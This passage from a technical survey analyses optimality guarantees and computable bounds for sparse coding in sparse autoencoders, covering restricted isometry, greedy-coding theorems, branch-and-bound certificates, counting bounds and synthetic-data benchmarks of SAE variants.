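$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every code z with at most k non-zeros. In other words, any k atoms behave almost as if they were orthogonal. Candès and co-authors showed in 2005 that a small enough δ makes sparse codes recoverable. Random dictionaries probably have the property for k nearly proportional to d, whereas coherence arguments stop at about √d. This is why engineers who can choose their own dictionary like random ones.

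The property has two drawbacks for SAEs. Checking it directly requires examining every set of k atoms, which is as impractical as coding by exhaustive search. It also fails when atoms are similar. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, a code with +1 on one and −1 on the other has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction has a squared length of only 0.2, so δ is at least 0.9. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version that covers only combinations of atoms that occur in the data, which is easy to measure on a trained SAE.

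As Das and Kempe note, theorems based on restricted isometry bound the difference between the estimated and true coefficients of a sparse signal. Converting these theorems into bounds on reconstruction error for arbitrary inputs gives only weak results.

### A guarantee that depends on the input

Das and Kempe looked for a condition that explains why greedy methods often do well even when the atoms are strongly correlated. They measure success by R², the share of the input's variance that a code explains (for a single vector, the share of its squared length). Suppose a greedy method has already chosen a set of atoms L. One can add the atoms of another set S to L one at a time, each on its own, and sum the gains in R². One can also add all of S at once. The submodularity ratio γ compares the two:

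$$\gamma=\min_{L,\,S}\ \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\big[R^2(L\cup\{i\})-R^2(L)\big]}{R^2(L\cup S)-R^2(L)},$$

where L ranges over subsets of the atoms that the greedy method ends up choosing, and S over sets of at most k other atoms. A low γ means that some atoms are valuable together but look nearly useless separately, which is the situation that misleads a greedy method.

The theorem applies to forward regression, a close relative of OMP that adds whichever atom most reduces the error after refitting. Each added atom closes at least a fraction γ/k of the remaining gap to the best R², so after k steps forward regression reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best R². For OMP, γ in the exponent is multiplied by an eigenvalue that is small when some group of 2k atoms is nearly dependent.

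In the three-atom example, forward regression first picks a₃, which explains 88.9% of the input. Adding either a₁ or a₂ alone raises this by 1.1 percentage points, while adding both raises it by 11.1. The ratio is 2.2/11.1 = 0.2, and no other choice of L and S gives a lower one. The theorem therefore guarantees 18% of the best R² for forward regression and only about 1% for OMP. Both reach 90%.

Das and Kempe saw the same pattern on real data. They predicted house prices in Boston from 15 features and life expectancy in different countries from 29 indicators. They chose up to 8 features and compared the results with exhaustive search. Forward regression was optimal or nearly optimal, and OMP was only slightly worse, although both data sets contained highly correlated pairs of features. In most cases γ was below 0.4, which guarantees at most about a third of the best R². When they ignored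 sets S that would add little to R², their estimates of γ rose to 0.8 or more.

For SAEs, a bound on R² can be a poor bound on error. The ratio is exactly 1 when S is a single atom, so γ as defined above can't exceed 1, and the theorem guarantees at most 63% of the best code's R². If the best code explains 90% of the variance, the guarantee is at most 57%, so the theorem allows at least 43% of the variance to go unexplained, compared with 10% for the best code.

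The other limit is that γ is hard to compute. In principle one can evaluate it for any dictionary and input, but the minimum ranges over a huge number of sets. Das and Kempe used at most 30 features and k ≤ 8 because several of the quantities they needed, including the optimum, are NP-hard to compute. Sampling sets doesn't help, since it gives only an upper bound on γ and the guarantee requires a lower bound. The smallest eigenvalue does give a lower bound, but if two atoms have cosine 0.9, that bound is at most 0.1, which guarantees less than 10% of the best R².

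Das and Kempe's baseline method is closer to what an SAE does. It ranks all atoms once by their correlation with the input, keeps the top k and refits the coefficients. Its R² is guaranteed to be at least the best R² multiplied by the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue for any k atoms. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9, that ratio is at most 0.1/1.9, or about 5%.

So none of these theorems currently guarantees the quality of a trained SAE's codes at the values of k that people use. But their conditions are only sufficient, so a dictionary that fails them may still be easy to code greedily, as with the house-price data. Failing them is not evidence that an SAE's codes are bad.

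### Learning the dictionary as well

Theorems about learning the dictionary usually assume that a true dictionary generated the data. If the data contain no noise, recovering that dictionary and its codes gives zero reconstruction error and so also solves the optimisation problem. Three well-known results show what such proofs need.

- Spielman, Wang and Wright, in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes. They assume a square dictionary, with as many atoms as dimensions, and random codes that are sufficiently sparse.
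- Agarwal and colleagues, in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2016), allowed more atoms than dimensions. They proved that alternating between codes and atoms converges to the true dictionary if that dictionary has the restricted isometry property and the starting point is already close, with an error of order 1/k². For k = 20, this is of order 1/400. Finding such a starting point takes another algorithm, which needs incoherent atoms.
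- Arora, Ge and Moitra, in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014), also allowed more atoms than dimensions. They assume low coherence and random sparse codes.

An SAE has many more atoms than dimensions, starts from random or generic weights, and learns coherent atoms. Features in text also co-occur in patterns that random codes lack. Valentin and colleagues likewise judge that the assumptions behind guarantees for alternating methods typically don't hold in practice.

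Other theorems limit what any algorithm can learn from a given amount of data. Valentin and colleagues cite a bound by Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2016) for data with Gaussian coefficients and Gaussian noise. The number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to m² and in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms therefore multiplies the minimum by 16. Put the other way round, the number of learnable atoms grows at most with the square root of the number of samples, just as the guaranteed k grows with the square root of the dimension. (A blog post by Valentin and colleagues gives squares instead of square roots in both cases, which contradicts their paper.)

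### Recovery theorems for SAEs

Chen and colleagues proved what they believe is the first guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. Their algorithm adjusts each neuron's bias until the neuron is active on a chosen fraction p of the inputs, while gradient descent trains the weights. The theorem says that every true feature ends up almost perfectly aligned with at least one neuron after a constant number of steps. It assumes that

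- the true features are random Gaussian vectors;
- every input contains exactly k of them, chosen uniformly at random, with equal coefficients in the simplified version;
- k stays constant as the number of features m grows;
- all neurons share one target frequency p within a certain range;
- the SAE is wide enough.

The width is the most demanding requirement. Ignoring constants, logarithms and small corrections, the SAE needs m · p^(−k) neurons, and p can be at most m^(−(1+1/k)/2), so it needs at least m^((k+3)/2) neurons. For k = 3 that is m³, or about 2 million neurons for 128 features. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 128 features, 512 neurons recovered most of them over a wide range of p. For 4,096 features and k = 20, the formula gives more than 10⁴¹ neurons. The theorem explains why matching a neuron's frequency to a feature's frequency helps, but it can't guarantee that an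 SAE of realistic size will recover the features. It also doesn't bound the reconstruction error, because it doesn't cover the neurons that match no feature.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the minimum of the SAE's loss instead of the training process in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assumed that features are independent and identically distributed, that no two atoms have a positive inner product, and that the SAE has at least as many neurons as features. Their SAE has no biases or L1 penalty, and its encoder weights are the transpose of its decoder weights. They proved that, in the limit where features are almost never active, the true dictionary minimises the loss and gives the true codes. Nearly every non-zero input then contains a single feature, so the result is close to the k = 1 case that the coherence condition always covers.

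Recovery can fail when several features are active, and it fails for different reasons in the two worked examples. In one, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reproduces the input exactly with two atoms instead of three, so even a perfect sparse solver would not return the true code.

In the other example, three atoms in a plane point 120° apart and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which misses a quarter of the input's squared length. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reproduce the input exactly, so the error is an amortisation gap that a better encoder could close on this input. Cui and colleagues conclude that complete disentanglement is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. Their theorems support this only for encoders with tied weights and no biases, which are more restricted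 than the encoders of most SAEs in use.

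## Lower bounds that can be computed

No guarantee proved in advance covers a trained SAE, but for a fixed dictionary a solver can still bound its distance from the optimum. The solver computes a lower bound on the error of any code for a given activation, and the amortisation gap is at most the encoder's error minus this bound. When the dictionary can also vary, the available bounds are much weaker, although the simplest one is still informative about an accurate SAE.

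### Certificates for L1 codes

L1 coding is a convex problem when the dictionary is fixed. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2024) writes it as a quadratic program with linear constraints. Such a problem has a dual, a second optimisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the minimum of the first.

To derive the bound, let x be an activation with the SAE's bias subtracted, z a code, and r = x − Dz the residual. The objective is ‖r‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Let u be any vector whose inner product with every atom is at most λ/2 in absolute value.

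1. The squared length of r − u can't be negative, so ‖r‖² ≥ 2uᵀr − ‖u‖².
2. The condition on u implies that λ‖z‖₁ ≥ 2uᵀDz.
3. Adding the two gives ‖r‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ≥ 2uᵀx − ‖u‖².

The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so it is a lower bound for every possible code. A good choice for u is the remainder r itself, shrunk by a factor t until it meets the condition. The distance between the objective and the bound is the duality gap:

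$$\text{gap}=\|r\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1-\big(2t\,r^\top x-t^2\|r\|^2\big),\qquad t=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{2\max_j|a_j^\top r|}\Big).$$

For non-negative codes, the largest positive inner product replaces the largest absolute one.

In the three-atom example with λ = 0.1, the code (0.85, 0.85, 0.15) has an objective of 0.1925. Its remainder is (0.05, 0.05, −0.05), whose inner product with all three atoms is exactly 0.05, so t = 1. The bound is also 0.1925, so the code is optimal. The code (0.95, 0.95, 0) has an objective of 0.195, which is only 0.0025 too high, but its duality gap is much larger, at 0.048, because a slightly wrong code gives a poor u.

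A researcher can put a ReLU SAE's own codes into this formula to get a valid upper bound on the amortisation gap without running a solver. To get a tight bound, one can run FISTA until its gap is negligible and then compare its objective value with the SAE's. Both bounds apply to error plus penalty, so they give little information about the best code with a fixed number of non-zeros.

### Branch and bound for L0 codes

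The standard exact method for the L0 problem is branch and bound. It tracks the error of the best code found so far and a lower bound on the error of every code, and stops when the two are equal.

1. **Relax.** Give each atom a switch that is 0 or 1, allow at most k switches to be on, and require each coefficient to be no larger than M times its switch, where M is a limit on the size of coefficients. Then let the switches take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes convex.
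2. **Bound.** The relaxed problem permits every code that the original permits, so its optimum can't be higher. A greedy method supplies an actual code, whose error is the upper bound.
3. **Branch.** Pick an atom and split the problem in two, one version with the atom's switch fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. Relax and bound both.
4. **Prune.** Discard any version whose lower bound is above the error of the best code found so far. Split the others again.

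Let x = (1, 1), with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), k = 1 and M = 1. Either atom alone leaves an error of 1. The relaxed problem turns both switches half on, reconstructs (½, ½) and has an error of 0.5, so the optimum lies between 0.5 and 1. The search then splits on the first atom. Excluding it leaves only the second, and including it rules out the second because k = 1. The error is 1 in both cases, so the lower bound rises to 1, matching the error already achieved, and the search ends.

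Pruning makes the method faster than exhaustive search. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, 99.5% of all possible sets leave out any given atom. If the lower bound without that atom exceeds the best known error, one comparison rules out all of those sets. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, therefore branch first on whichever atom in their current best code would raise the loss most if removed.

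The bound in the second step doesn't require an exact solution of the relaxed problem. By the same argument as for L1 codes, any vector u gives

$$\|x-Dz\|^2\ \ge\ 2u^\top x-\|u\|^2-2M\,\big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } |a_j^\top u|\big)$$

for every code with at most k non-zeros, none larger than M. With u = (½, ½), this gives the 0.5 of the small example. The search can therefore stop at any moment and still report a valid bound.

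Without the limit M, a solution to the relaxed problem can switch every atom on by a tiny amount and still use large coefficients. If the atoms span the whole space, as an SAE's normally do, such a solution can reproduce every input exactly, so the bound is zero. A ridge penalty, λ₂ times the sum of the squared coefficients, also prevents this, and the fast solvers use one. But the certified minimum V is then the minimum of error plus ridge, and a code whose squared coefficients sum to B can have an error as low as V − λ₂B. The certificate therefore gives a useful bound on the error alone only when λ₂ is small.

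### What solvers have certified

Most work on exact methods is about regression, which predicts an outcome from a few of many features. The mathematics is the same, with samples in place of dimensions and features in place of atoms. Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab (2021), in *Sparse Regression at Scale*, built a solver whose objective includes a fixed penalty for each non-zero coefficient and a ridge penalty. They counted a problem as solved when the lower bound came within 1% of the best value found for this objective. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi instead fix k, the number of non-zeros allowed, as a TopK SAE does.

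| Solver | Dimensions | Atoms | Non-zeros | Time | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazimeh and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 4 seconds | under 1% |
| the same | 1,000 | 10,000 | 15 | 166 seconds | under 1% |
| the same | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 hours (limit) | 10% |
| the same | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 2 hours (limit) | 42% |
| the same | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 19 minutes | under 1% |
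| Liu, Shafiee and Lodi | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 79 seconds | 0.0% |
| the same, drug-response data | 822 | 2,300 | 5 | 41 seconds | 0.0% |

All rows but the last use synthetic data with a known sparse code and added noise. In the first five rows, the true code explains about five-sixths of the variance.

The running time depends largely on the regularisation. With 100,000 atoms and 10 non-zeros, Hazimeh and colleagues needed half a second with a strong ridge, 34 seconds with one a tenth as large, and 545 seconds with one a hundredth as large. The middle setting recovered the true coefficients best. They also solved a genetics problem with 71 samples and 8.4 million features in under a minute for codes of up to 15 non-zeros, using a ridge chosen by cross-validation.

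Liu, Shafiee and Lodi set λ₂ to 1 throughout, but its effect differs between their two rows. In the synthetic data, each atom has a squared length of around 16,000, so the ridge hardly matters. In the drug-response data, they scaled the atoms to unit length, so a ridge of 1 halves the coefficient of an atom that overlaps with no other, and the certificate is for a problem rather far from plain reconstruction.

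In *Une véritable approche ℓ0 pour l'apprentissage de dictionnaire*, Liu, Canu and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver within dictionary learning. They coded 8 × 8 pixel image patches with 100 atoms and k = 20, which allows about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of atoms per patch. They alternated 30 times between updating the dictionary and coding more than 35,000 patches with the commercial solver Gurobi. A fast local method supplied the starting codes and an estimate of M.

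They describe the codes as globally optimal, but they stopped the solver after 50 seconds per patch and did not report the remaining optimality gaps, so some codes may not have been proved optimal. An M estimated from a local solution is also a guess, and the bound is invalid if the best code has a coefficient larger than M. They judged the method by how well it removed noise. It beat K-SVD on all five test images when the noise was strong and lost on all five when it was weak. Because they compared the output with the clean image, we can't tell from either result which method reconstructed its input better. *Mixed Integer Programming for Sparse Coding*, the later journal version, names computing time as the main disadvantage.

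### Certifying a sample of tokens

None of these experiments used an SAE's dictionary. The solvers can handle a million atoms, so the number of atoms would be less of an obstacle than other differences.

The search slows down as k, the number of active atoms, grows. Hazimeh and colleagues solved a problem with 10 non-zeros in a few seconds, but with 20 the search was unfinished after two hours. SAEs commonly use 20 to 100 active atoms. Similar atoms also slow the search. If an atom has a near-duplicate, leaving it out barely raises the bound, so the search can't prune that branch and has to follow both. When Hazimeh and colleagues raised the correlation between neighbouring features from 0.1 to 0.9, the time for 10,000 features rose from 4 to 530 seconds, and with 100,000 features a gap of 13% remained after two hours.

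Real activations also lack a clean cut-off between atoms that belong in the code and those that don't. The closest these experiments come to this is a run where Hazimeh and colleagues lowered the penalty per non-zero so far that the best code found often included atoms beyond the 10 true ones. No solver finished within an hour. With 10,000 features, their own solver still had gaps of 3% under the strongest ridge penalty and 73% under the weakest.

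The number of inputs is easier to deal with. The amortisation gap is an average over tokens, so a random sample is enough to estimate it. For each sampled token, one records

- the encoder's error;
- the error of the best code that the search finds with the same number of non-zeros;
- the lower bound when the search stops.

Subtracting the second number from the encoder's error gives a lower bound on that token's amortisation gap, and subtracting the third gives an upper bound. Suppose the three numbers average 20%, 15% and 12% of the variance. The average amortisation gap is then between 5% and 8%, apart from sampling error. If the upper bounds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging over 1,000 tokens estimates their mean to within about 0.6 points at 95% confidence. At two hours per token, this takes 100 machines less than a day.

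Tokens on which the search runs out of time should stay in the sample with whatever bound they reached, since dropping them would remove the hardest cases. Many SAEs fix only the average L0, so some tokens get more atoms than others, and the best codes might divide the atoms among tokens differently. Adding a penalty λ₀ to the error for each non-zero gives a bound that holds for any division. If V is the average certified minimum of this penalized error, no codes with an average L0 of K can have an average error below V − λ₀K.

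Even a perfect result would leave the dictionary gap open. In the example, it could be anything up to 15% of the variance.

### When the dictionary is free as well

Squared error is never negative, so zero is a lower bound for every dictionary and every k. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.8 can therefore gain at most 0.2 of the variance from better codes and atoms together, and one at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. Anyone who considers such a gain unimportant needs no tighter bound. However, this bound doesn't limit the ratio of the SAE's error to the optimal error, since the optimum could be anywhere between zero and the SAE's error.

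The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M is between 0.018 and 0.166 away from the joint L0 optimum. The minimum distance comes from their better solution, and the maximum from the zero bound.

Principal component analysis gives a lower bound on reconstruction error, because no dictionary of m atoms can reconstruct the data better than the first m principal components. But the bound is zero once m reaches d, because d components reproduce the data completely, and SAEs nearly always have more atoms than dimensions. The first k components don't give a valid bound, because each input can use a different k atoms. For example, if half the data lies along one axis and half along a perpendicular one, with equal spread, the first component leaves half the variance unexplained, while two atoms with k = 1 leave none.

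Branch and bound doesn't extend easily to the joint problem, because reordering the atoms or flipping their signs gives a very large number of equally good solutions, and the search would have to deal with all of them. *Convex Coding* (Bradley, 2012) proposed a convex relaxation of the joint problem, but finding the next atom to add may be a non-convex problem.

### A counting bound for random data

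For random data, a counting argument gives a lower bound that holds for every dictionary of a given size. A dictionary of m atoms has only C(m, k) sets of k atoms, each set spans a subspace of at most k dimensions, and a random vector is unlikely to lie close to any of these subspaces.

Suppose x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, so that its expected squared length is d.

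1. For one fixed set of atoms, the part of x that the set can explain is its projection onto their span. The expected length of this projection is at most √k.
2. Moving x by some distance changes that length by no more than the same distance. A standard result on Gaussian variables then says that the longest of N such projections has an expected length of at most √k + √(2 ln N).
3. The longest projection also changes no faster than x does, so its variance is at most 1. Its expected square is therefore at most the square of that expression plus 1.
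4. Setting N = C(m, k) and dividing by d gives

$$\text{explained variance}\ \le\ \frac{\big(\sqrt{k}+\sqrt{2\ln\binom{m}{k}}\big)^2+1}{d}.$$

With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, ln C(m, k) is about 124, so the bound is ((4.47 + 15.75)² + 1) / 2,304 ≈ 410 / 2,304, or about 18%. No dictionary of this size can explain more than that share of such noise, regardless of the training algorithm or the time spent on coding.

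Fletcher and co-authors used information theory to obtain a sharper result in 2006, and *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) gives a slightly more general proof. A code with k non-zeros is a compressed description of x. Naming 20 atoms out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, and the coefficients take more. Shannon's theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe a random vector at a given error, and a sparse code can't use fewer. The resulting formula is exact only in the limit of infinite dimension, so the last column below is approximate.

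| Dimensions | Atoms | k | Bound derived above | Jeong and Kim's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 20 | 18% | 15% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 50 | 40% | 29% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 100 | 71% | 46% |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | 20 | 24% | 19% |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | 100 | none (over 100%) | 58% |
| 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 98% | 56% |

Multiplying the number of atoms by 16 adds only a few points at k = 20, whereas raising k to 100 adds far more. In *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, Akçakaya and Tarokh reach a similar limit by adding up the areas of a sphere that lie near each subspace. Their limit is for complex vectors, so its constants don't apply directly to activations.

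Jeong and Kim also proved that a simple greedy method attains the limit when the number of atoms grows exponentially with the dimension. They warn that this requires a dictionary that represents every signal about equally well with a single atom. The result doesn't show that greedy coding is near-optimal on an SAE's dictionary.

All these limits apply to fresh samples, since a dictionary with an atom at every training vector reconstructs even pure noise perfectly.

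For real activations, the counting bound serves as a null reference, the best score that the same number of atoms and non-zeros could reach on structureless data. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance of unseen activations with 4,096 atoms and k = 20 captures structure that isotropic noise lacks. But the 18% limit applies only to the noise, so an SAE that exceeds it on activations may still be far from its own optimum. For example, vectors that each combine 20 atoms of a suitable 4,096-atom dictionary can have exactly the same covariance as isotropic noise, yet that dictionary explains all of their variance.

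A fairer reference would be Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations. The derivation still works, but the bound soon becomes useless as the variances grow unequal. With equal variances, each principal component holds 0.04% of the total. Once the largest holds 0.4%, the formula for 4,096 atoms and k = 20 allows an explained variance of 100%. The information-theoretic route could in principle give a bound for the activations themselves, but it requires their differential entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over the space and is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

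## Synthetic data with a known answer

Nobody knows the best dictionary for real activations, so the zero bound is often the only available limit on the dictionary gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by making their own data. They choose a ground-truth dictionary, draw sparse codes at random, multiply the two and train an SAE on the result. If they add no noise and allow the SAE as many atoms and non-zeros as the ground truth, the true dictionary and codes reconstruct the data perfectly. The optimal error is therefore zero, and the SAE's whole error is its optimality gap.

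### Swapping in the truth

Synthetic data can also help locate the source of an error, because a researcher can replace one learned part at a time with the true one.

| Dictionary | Source of the codes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| true | slow solver | whether anyone can recover the codes at all |
| true | encoder trained for that dictionary | the amortisation gap alone |
| learned | slow solver | the dictionary gap, plus any error of the solver |
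| learned | the SAE's own encoder | both gaps together |
| none | encoder trained to output the true codes | the limits of the encoder's design |

Most of these studies measure agreement with the truth as well as reconstruction error. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $z_i$ be the true coefficient of feature i across all inputs and $\hat z_j$ the learned coefficient of atom j. Then

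$$\text{MCC}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\operatorname{corr}(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where π is the one-to-one pairing of features with atoms that makes the sum largest. An MCC of 1 means that the learned codes equal the true ones apart from the order, sign and scale of the atoms. Some researchers use the same formula to compare atoms, with cosine similarity in place of correlation.

MCC and squared error can rank two SAEs differently. Every feature counts equally in the MCC, but a rare feature contributes little to the squared error. The MCC also ignores scale, so the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty doesn't lower it. When the MCC compares atoms, even random atoms score above zero. In 768 dimensions, a random atom has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 random features. In 100 dimensions with 3,200 features, the cosine is about 0.35.

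### Why one layer cannot recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem concerns the encoder's design, so it holds no matter how long training lasts. Their proof compares matrix ranks, but an equivalent argument uses only inner products.

Suppose an encoder recovers every code that has two positive coefficients. Let $w_i$ be its weights for atom i and $b_i$ its bias. When atoms $d_i$ and $d_j$ are active with coefficients s and t, the output for atom i has to be s. ReLU and TopK both leave the outputs they keep unchanged, so

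$$s\,(w_i^\top d_i)+t\,(w_i^\top d_j)+b_i=s\qquad\text{for all positive } s \text{ and } t.$$

1. This can hold for all s and t only if $w_i^\top d_i=1$, $w_i^\top d_j=0$ and $b_i=0$.
2. The same is true for every other pair, so $w_i$ must be perpendicular to every atom except its own.
3. No atom can then be a combination of the others, because $w_i$ has an inner product of 0 with any such combination and 1 with $d_i$.
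4. The atoms are therefore linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more atoms than dimensions.

Three atoms in a plane, 120° apart, show the conflict. To read the first coefficient correctly whether the second or the third atom is also active, $w_1$ must be perpendicular to both of those atoms, and only the zero vector is. If $w_1$ is perpendicular to the second atom alone, the encoder reads the first coefficient correctly when the first and second atoms are active. But when the first and third atoms are active with coefficients s and t, it returns s − t instead of s.

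O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier theorems about ReLU autoencoders don't contradict theirs. Those theorems assume random codes and weights that start close to the true dictionary, and they guarantee the right atoms only with high probability. The argument also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or iterations, since they can correct a first guess. Even when its code is wrong, a ReLU encoder may reproduce an input exactly by using more atoms than the true code does.

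### Better encoders during and after training

To see how much the encoder matters in practice, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 sources in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They compared the SAE's one-layer encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has a hidden layer between input and code, and with iterative solvers.

Both encoders were first trained directly on the true codes. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher in MCC than the other encoder. Since both had the right answers as targets, the difference comes from the encoder's design. The encoders were then trained to reconstruct the inputs with the true dictionary held fixed. The MLP again did better, this time by nearly 10%, and a solver that optimised each input's code separately did best.

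The result changed when neither the codes nor the dictionary was supplied. An iterative method then helped during training but made little difference afterwards. Running a solver on the SAE's learned dictionary gave about the same MCC as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which optimises the codes individually throughout training, scored over 10% higher on the codes, and its atoms were about 10% closer to the true ones.

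These runs are small, and O'Neill and colleagues say that their implementations were far from optimal. When they used least-angle regression, a classical algorithm for the L1 problem, both codes and atoms improved markedly. They repeated only the first comparison at a larger scale, with 1,000 sources, 20 of them active, and 200 dimensions, and found a slightly bigger advantage for the MLP.

The swap by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which FISTA succeeded only with the true dictionary, used 5,000 training samples and up to 10,000 latent variables, 10 of them active at a time. They report an MCC with the true dictionary of at least 0.95 in their results section but at least 0.83 in their conclusion. The higher figure is for inputs with the same combinations of active variables as the training data, and the lower one is for combinations withheld from training, which may explain the difference,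 although they don't discuss it. By either figure, the problem is solvable with the right dictionary.

With the dictionaries of trained SAEs, the MCC was mostly between 0.15 and 0.4, whether the codes came from the encoder, from FISTA starting at zero or from FISTA starting at the encoder's output. These runs used an L1 penalty of 0.1. Other penalties gave somewhat larger gains, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 variables, but the MCC was still far below the result with the true dictionary.

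TopK was an exception. With 100 variables, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 even on the withheld combinations. In a separate test at the same size, the TopK encoder levelled off at around 0.4, so the encoder is the main weakness in this case. It is unclear whether this holds at larger sizes, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues give conflicting figures. In the text, they report a cosine of 0.2 to 0.35 for SAEs with 5,000 variables and say TopK's advantage is gone, but a figure caption gives TopK's cosine as above 0.9 at all sizes.

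They also tried classical dictionary learning, using FISTA to compute the codes. It worked well up to about 500 variables, but its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000. They conclude that learning the dictionary at scale is the central unsolved problem.

A shortage of data could explain much of this failure. With 5,000 samples and 10 of 10,000 variables active in each, each variable is active only about five times. In the experiment with 100 variables, the classical method had an MCC of about 0.5 when each variable was active about 10 times, and 0.98 when each was active about 100 times. The experiment with 10,000 variables therefore doesn't show how the classical method would do with enough samples. More data made little difference for ReLU and TopK SAEs, which stayed below 0.45 even with 100,000 samples of the 100-variable data. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each atom, got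 worse with more data.

A more powerful encoder can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a toy problem with three variables in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder then recovered the codes almost perfectly for the pairs of active variables in the training data. When they tested a new pair, it encoded every input with the variables from the old pairs. The amortisation gap is an average over inputs, so a small gap on the training distribution doesn't guarantee a small gap elsewhere.

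### Similar error, different features

Many people judge an SAE by its explained variance rather than by its codes or atoms, assuming that an SAE with few active atoms can reconstruct well only if its atoms are right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they used BatchTopK, which limits the number of non-zeros per batch instead of per input, and Matryoshka, which also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

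In the first setting, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

The other three types could have failed for two reasons. If TopK's error was also much lower than theirs, they failed to minimise the error, and a better optimiser would have found the features. If TopK's error was about the same, an SAE's error doesn't show whether its dictionary is right. In discussing this setting, Korznikov and colleagues give the explained variance of the three types that failed but not of TopK, so we can't tell which reason is correct.

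We do know how far the three were from the joint optimum, because the data contain no noise and the true codes have an average L0 of 20. The true solution therefore satisfies the same limit with zero error. BatchTopK and JumpReLU missed this optimum by about 33% of the variance. Their reconstruction was not near-optimal in the second sense, so we can't tell from their failure how dictionaries with error close to the optimum would do.

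An explained variance of 67% is also less impressive in 100 dimensions than it sounds. A random direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with the nearest of 3,200 random atoms, so one atom explains about 12% of the direction's squared length. If each of 20 greedy steps removed 10% of what was left, they would explain 88% in total. By this rough estimate, a slow solver could explain more variance with a random dictionary than these three SAEs did with trained ones.

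Even with the true dictionary, the one-layer encoder has difficulty identifying the active atoms in this setting. If its weights are the atoms, around 50 inactive atoms typically have a larger inner product with the input than an average active atom does, because their small overlaps with the 20 active features add up. Trained weights and biases may reduce this interference, but a TopK SAE could still plausibly have nearly perfect atoms and mediocre explained variance.

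In the second setting, Korznikov and colleagues gave the features very unequal frequencies, as in real activations. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If TopK's recovered atoms are accurate, its dictionary could therefore explain nearly all the variance, except for a few percent lost on inputs with more than 20 active features. Most of the 29% that TopK left unexplained would then be an amortisation gap. The other three lack many features that matter for reconstruction, so more of their error probably comes from the dictionary. Explained variance alone therefore can't show how much of an SAE's error comes from its dictionary and how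 much from amortisation.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Here "recovery" is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned atom.

| SAE type | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
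|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

On this benchmark, lower error almost always goes with better recovery. Any set of codes that meets an L0 limit on every input also meets that limit on average. TopK's result therefore proves that at least 89.7% of the variance can be explained with an average L0 of 20. BatchTopK explained about 10 percentage points less, so it failed to minimise the error, and its high error was a useful warning sign. Matryoshka's shortfall is weaker evidence of such a failure, because its training loss also includes the reconstructions from parts of the dictionary.

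### An SAE narrower than the truth
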